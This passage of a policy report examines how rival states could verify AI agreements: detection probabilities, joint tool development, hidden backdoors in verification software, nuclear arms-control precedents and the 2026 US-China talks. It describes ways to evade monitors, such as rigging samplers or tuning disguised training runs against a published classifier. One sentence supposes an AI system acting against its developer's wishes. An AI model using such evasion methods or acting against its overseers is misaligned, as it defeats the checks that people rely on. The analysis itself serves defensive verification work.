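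AI could speed up the loop. Better software can find more violations in the same data, but it can also extract more secrets from it. Daley concludes that a better monitoring system can make an agreement harder to reach.

This is an argument rather than a measured effect. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better software raises both the chance of detection and the value of the leak, so the result depends on which rises faster. The loop can also stop, as it did in the INF negotiations. The United States first demanded almost unlimited access but settled for less, partly because Soviet inspectors could have entered its own factories.

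Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides could test claims about how easy it is to cheat. The panel would publish its conclusions and how certain it was of them, but keep the methods of cheating secret. He expects this to slow the loop but not break it.

### Partial checks and combinations

A check with gaps can still deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman find that detection never has to be certain, because a state that benefits from an agreement has something to lose. Cankaya argues that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A 30% chance of detection each year becomes about 83% over five years, as long as each year's chance is independent. Cankaya adds that the consequences have to come soon enough to matter.

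Several weak checks can also work together. If four independent methods each have a 30% chance of detecting a secret project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. The benefit is smaller if one trick defeats several of them. For example, hiding a data centre defeats every check that works only at known sites. Each additional check also gives the verifier more information to combine.

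Scher lists 28 methods that could help enforce limits on research. One is to reward whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. A whistleblower could reveal an undeclared project, but might also hand over secrets unrelated to the agreement. Scher thinks even unreliable evidence can be useful if it prompts further investigation.

A reader commenting on an online draft of Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute* suggests starting with coarse checks for similar reasons. Cloud companies already collect data that could help show whether chips are training a model or running one. Inspectors would look more closely only if the answer was unclear, so most sites would face only the less intrusive check.

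Other readers doubt that Cankaya's programs for judging how people use AI could deter cheating, because the programs would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a compliant state averages three false alarms per check of 3,000 records. If it starts breaking the rules in 0.05% of its records, the average rises to 4.5 alarms. A single check with five alarms would prove little, since a compliant state would have five or more about 18% of the time.

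Repeated checks can distinguish the two cases. After 20 checks, the compliant state would have about 60 alarms and the cheating state about 90, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But this works only if both sides know the normal rate of false alarms. A state that cheated from the first day could make its higher alarm rate look normal, so the parties would have to measure the rate beforehand on records they knew showed no cheating.

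Deterrence also assumes that someone is deciding whether to cheat. One of the readers points out that an AI system acting against its developer's wishes may not care whether anyone catches it. The threat of losing an agreement might persuade a government to test its systems more carefully, but it cannot deter violations that the government does not know its systems are committing.

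## Developing verification tools together with a rival

Once two rivals have agreed on which claim to verify and how much the check may reveal, they need tools to carry it out. If one side builds the tools alone, the other has little reason to trust them. Bucknall and colleagues expect joint development to increase trust in the tools and help them fit both sides' existing equipment. They want the two sides to cooperate as far down the technical stack as possible, since trusting a program requires trusting the chips and operating system that run it. But those lower layers also contain much of what a state wants to hide.

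### What the partners learn about each other

Suppose American and Chinese engineers develop a meter that estimates how much computation a group of chips performs from the power they draw. To calibrate it, the engineers need to know how much power each type of chip draws when it multiplies numbers, moves data or waits, even if they never connect the meter to a real model. A rival could use the same figures to work out how efficient the chip is and where it loses time.

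The partners could calibrate the meter on chips that anyone can buy. Or they could agree only on its interface, such as the format of its readings, and let each side build an adapter for its own chips. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a similar division for research on protecting model weights, in which countries would share standards but keep their own implementations secret. However, either side could rig its adapter, so the other would want to examine it, which might reveal the details the adapter was meant to hide.

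Designing a secure tool also means discussing ways to attack it. If one team insists on shielding a cable that most engineers consider safe, the other may conclude that its partner's intelligence service can read signals from such cables. If the first team says nothing, the finished tool will have a weakness that either side could exploit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that, in talks between the two governments on AI safety, neither side should share specialised knowledge from fields such as biology or explain how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data. It also wants US officials to work closely with AI developers, who know their own products best, so that the officials don't give away secrets by accident.

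Refusing to discuss a topic can be revealing too. If one side will talk about every kind of data centre except those with a certain cooling system, the other will want to know what those centres contain. Excluding a broad category from the start, such as all military sites, gives away less.

Some devices are simple enough to share safely. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The optical splitters in Cankaya's design might be a similar starting point for AI verification.

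Joint work can also become a political problem at home. From 1994 to 1999, American and Chinese nuclear scientists worked together on arms control and the security of nuclear material. They agreed on security rules beforehand and shared general techniques rather than weapon designs. The exchange ended the same year a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets.

### How a partner could plant a backdoor

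Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could insert a "verification backdoor", a hidden flaw that lets the partner pretend to comply. It could hide such a flaw in the program that chooses which records to check. Cankaya's system, for example, relies on random sampling to catch a state that falsifies records. If the state's engineers helped write the random-number generator and could predict its output, the state would know in advance which records the verifier would choose. It could then falsify any of the others without being caught.

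In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published a standard that contained a flaw of this kind. The flaw was in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped design. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's two published constants could have kept a secret number linking them. Anyone with that number could see a short stretch of the generator's output and predict the rest. Nobody could tell from the constants alone whether anyone had kept such a number. NIST did not advise against using the generator until 2013, after newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened it.

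Public review had therefore found the danger within about a year, but people still used the generator. Partners in a verification project would need to agree beforehand that an unexplained constant is reason enough to reject a design. They could also require constants that nobody is free to choose, such as the digits of pi.

To make backdoors easier to find, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and offering large bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). Outsiders can then read the code, but the program on the machine may not match it. Each side should therefore compile the published code into a working program and check that the two programs are identical, byte for byte. The compiler could also be rigged, so they should repeat the process with a second compiler from a different source.

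For further protection, two teams could write the same tool from one specification, without seeing each other's code, and run both versions on the same data. If one version contains a backdoor, their results should differ when someone uses the backdoor. This method would not have exposed the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG, because the flaw was in the specification and both teams would have copied it.

Bounties work only if reporting a flaw pays better than selling it. A company may offer a researcher $100,000, but a state that depends on a backdoor to hide a banned project could offer far more. Several independent reviewers are harder to bribe. If each has a 50% chance of finding a backdoor, the chance that at least one of three finds it is 87.5%, though it is lower if they all use the same methods.

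These precautions work much better for software than for chips, because nobody can copy a chip and compare it byte for byte. *If you can't trust then verify*, an online essay about Cankaya's design, argues that "mutually-trusted silicon is (likely) a non-starter". Each side fears that the other's spies would slip something into a shared design, but is willing to trust its own domestic chips. Joint development may therefore work best if it produces a common specification from which each side builds its own device.

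### The cost of openness

Publishing a verification tool also lets cheaters practise evading it. Suppose the partners release a classifier that uses power readings to recognise AI training. A state could privately run the classifier on thousands of disguised training runs, adjusting the disguise until the classifier no longer recognised them. The verifier would not see these attempts, so they would carry no risk of detection. Other states and companies could do the same, including some outside the agreement.

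Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except its secret key. Verification tools designed under this assumption can be public. For example, knowing how a hash function works does not help a prover forge a record, and knowing how many records the verifier samples does not reveal which ones. A classifier is harder to make public safely because its weaknesses lie in the program itself.

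Some material must stay secret whatever the design. For the biological weapons test that Harack describes, the partners could publish the program that runs the test and scores the answers, but not the questions.

Daley, who wants a trusted panel to test ways of cheating and keep the methods secret, also suggests rules for such tests. The partners would disclose who is funding the tests and agree beforehand on what kind of attacker to assume. Independent teams would repeat the tests, and every result would come with a confidence interval. The public might then learn that a tool detects between 70% and 85% of hidden runs of a given size, but not how the rest avoided detection. Publishing these rates would also show a cheater which of several tools is the weakest. But if the rates were kept secret, critics of both governments could assume they were very low.

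### Three precedents from nuclear arms control

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States delayed ratifying the treaty, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Soviet Union favoured distant seismometers, while the United States favoured a cable buried close to the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes more and more of the cable, so electrical pulses sent down the cable return sooner. Engineers can use the timing of these pulses to calculate the speed of the shock wave, and from that the size of the explosion.

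In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tested their verification methods on two nuclear explosions, one in Nevada in August and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. Scientists from each country brought their equipment to the other's test site. A cable used for the measurements could also pick up an electrical pulse from the bomb that revealed something about its design. The treaty's detailed rules, which the two governments signed in 1990, therefore let the host use devices to keep such signals out of the visitors' recordings. The treaty entered into force that December. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control, although relations between the two countries were also improving quickly at the time.

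The Group of Scientific Experts began work in Geneva in 1976, long before governments were ready to ban all nuclear tests. Its members, who came from both sides of the Cold War, designed a worldwide network of seismic stations and tested it in three large exercises. In 1984 the stations exchanged brief measurements, such as a tremor's arrival time, and in 1991 they also exchanged full recordings. The third exercise, which started in 1995, became a working prototype of the monitoring system in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996.

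The scientists could test the stations on earthquakes, which happen every day and are not any country's secret. The Group's instructions also barred it from judging whether the network would be good enough to verify a ban. The scientists could therefore agree on what the instruments detected while their governments still disagreed about how much detection was enough.

Britain and Norway started working together in 2007 on ways to verify that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so British scientists could not show their partners a real warhead. For an exercise in Norway in 2009, the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state, and a British team played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons.

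The "warhead" contained radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. Cobalt-60 gives off gamma rays at two well-known energies, so the partners could build a detector and an information barrier that recognised it. They could discuss every part of the equipment freely because it measured nothing secret. The inspectors also practised following the container through a site where guards and covers kept them from seeing other things. In 2010 the partners held a second exercise in Britain, this time with Norwegian inspectors.

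The exercises showed that two countries could design such a barrier together and use it in a realistic inspection. But a detector that recognises cobalt still has to be adapted to plutonium, and the inspectors could not confirm that the object they were given at the start was a real warhead. Britain and Norway are also allies, so neither had much reason to rig the equipment.

### Openly released models as stand-ins

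Partners developing verification tools for AI can use stand-ins that resemble the real systems much more closely than cobalt resembles a warhead. Some developers publish the weights of their models, so both partners can run an identical copy. They could use it to test whether a network tap records traffic correctly and whether isolated computers can repeat a calculation exactly, and to measure how long a zero-knowledge proof takes.

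They could also measure what a tool leaks. Feng and Stiller used open models in a similar way when they trained them to memorise made-up secrets. For a verification tool, the test could work like this:

1. One team tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the team runs the open model on 64 chips, and if it lands tails, on 128.
2. The tool checks a claim that is true in both cases, such as a limit on total computation.
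3. The other team studies everything it received, including the timing, and guesses which setting the first team used.
4. The teams repeat this 100 times.

If nothing leaks, the guesses should be right about half the time. A team that gets 65 out of 100 right has almost certainly found a leak, because it would do that well by luck only about once in 550 times. If it gets 50 right, its true success rate could be as high as about 59%, at 95% confidence, and a more skilled team might do better. The test also covers only the secret the partners chose to vary.

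An open model is an imperfect substitute for a secret training run when rivals test verification tools together. Developers who publish weights usually withhold much of their training data and code, so the partners would have to train a small model themselves. A tool that works on one server may also fail in a data centre with 100,000 chips, where machines break down and many jobs run at once. A joint exercise also can't reproduce the effort that a state would put into cheating if its security depended on it.

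Joint tests could still reveal something new about a model whose weights are open. If a test found a new way to defeat the model's safeguards, the same method might work on a closed model, and both partners would have it. They could reduce this risk by testing tools that count or compare calculations before tools that search a model's behaviour.

### Proposals for joint research in 2026

The least revealing form of cooperation is for each country to do its own research and exchange a limited amount. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel" and describes it as modest and pragmatic. For verification, the two countries could each build a tool from the same public specification, test it on the same open model and compare results.

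Either side could misreport its results. To prevent this, each could send the other a set of invented records with a few violations hidden among them, along with a cryptographic commitment to the correct answers. The recipient would run its tool and report which records it had flagged. The sender would then open the commitment, and both would see how many violations the tool had caught, without either having to let foreign engineers into its laboratories.

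Daley also thinks cooperation could start with parallel national or unofficial exercises. He sees the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, but warns that two decades would be too long for AI. He wants AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies, government agencies and independent scientists to run short cycles of tests and revise them as they go. The tests would measure what each tool detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, though that work did not show that the method would hold up against a state.

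Shih and colleagues, a group from China and Western countries, published a paper on US-China verification on 24 November 2026. The checkable claims they discuss have to be much more precise than most AI governance goals. A goal such as "AI must not help terrorists make biological weapons" is too vague to verify. A checkable version might be "before release, every model trained with more than 10^25 operations scored below 20% on the agreed biology test". To write it, the two sides would have to agree on which models count, what to measure, where to set the limit and when the test must take place. They might also discover that they disagree about the goal itself.

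Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Their paper is a small example of joint research, although writing about verification together is much easier than building a device.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a September newsletter post, Panda (2026) and James McKeon proposed an expert verification exchange. Both have worked on nuclear weapons issues and want AI researchers to learn from that field. They urge people to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. They point out that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expect the same for AI.

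Some proposals go beyond research and describe equipment that states could install. Harack and colleagues think that serious efforts could make it possible within a few years to verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres. One of their schemes would need special-purpose verification devices in those data centres and a neutral data centre like the one Harack proposes.

### Where the official talks stand

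As of late November 2026, the two governments were discussing AI but had not announced any of the work on verification that IFP recommends. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a news report in Chinese, they held their first round of talks in the United States in September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the teams, which agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and scheduled the next round for 27 November.

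Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or how they would apply.

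Bessent was slightly more specific. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says the leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He does not mention any way to verify this. Doing so would be difficult because the evidence would lie inside each country's military command.

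The topics suggested for the November round do not include verification either. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary, lists three: how to classify AI risks, how to report incidents, and how to involve more countries. The first two could still help later, because they cover questions that an agreement would need to answer before anyone could verify that a state had kept to it. The commentary's examples include what counts as a major risk, how soon a state must report an incident, and what should happen if it fails to.

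Opinions differ on how far the talks can go. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", although he thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more room to talk. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argued before one of the leaders' summits that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue alongside pressure through export controls. Such controls could also hinder joint research. Bucknall and colleagues note that export controls cover some encryption software, which many verification tools would need.

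Neither the US nor the Chinese government is well prepared to test the tools. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main US agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China has stricter rules, but divides responsibility among several ministries and agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety. Both countries would therefore have to build up their own testing capacity before they could test the tools in parallel.
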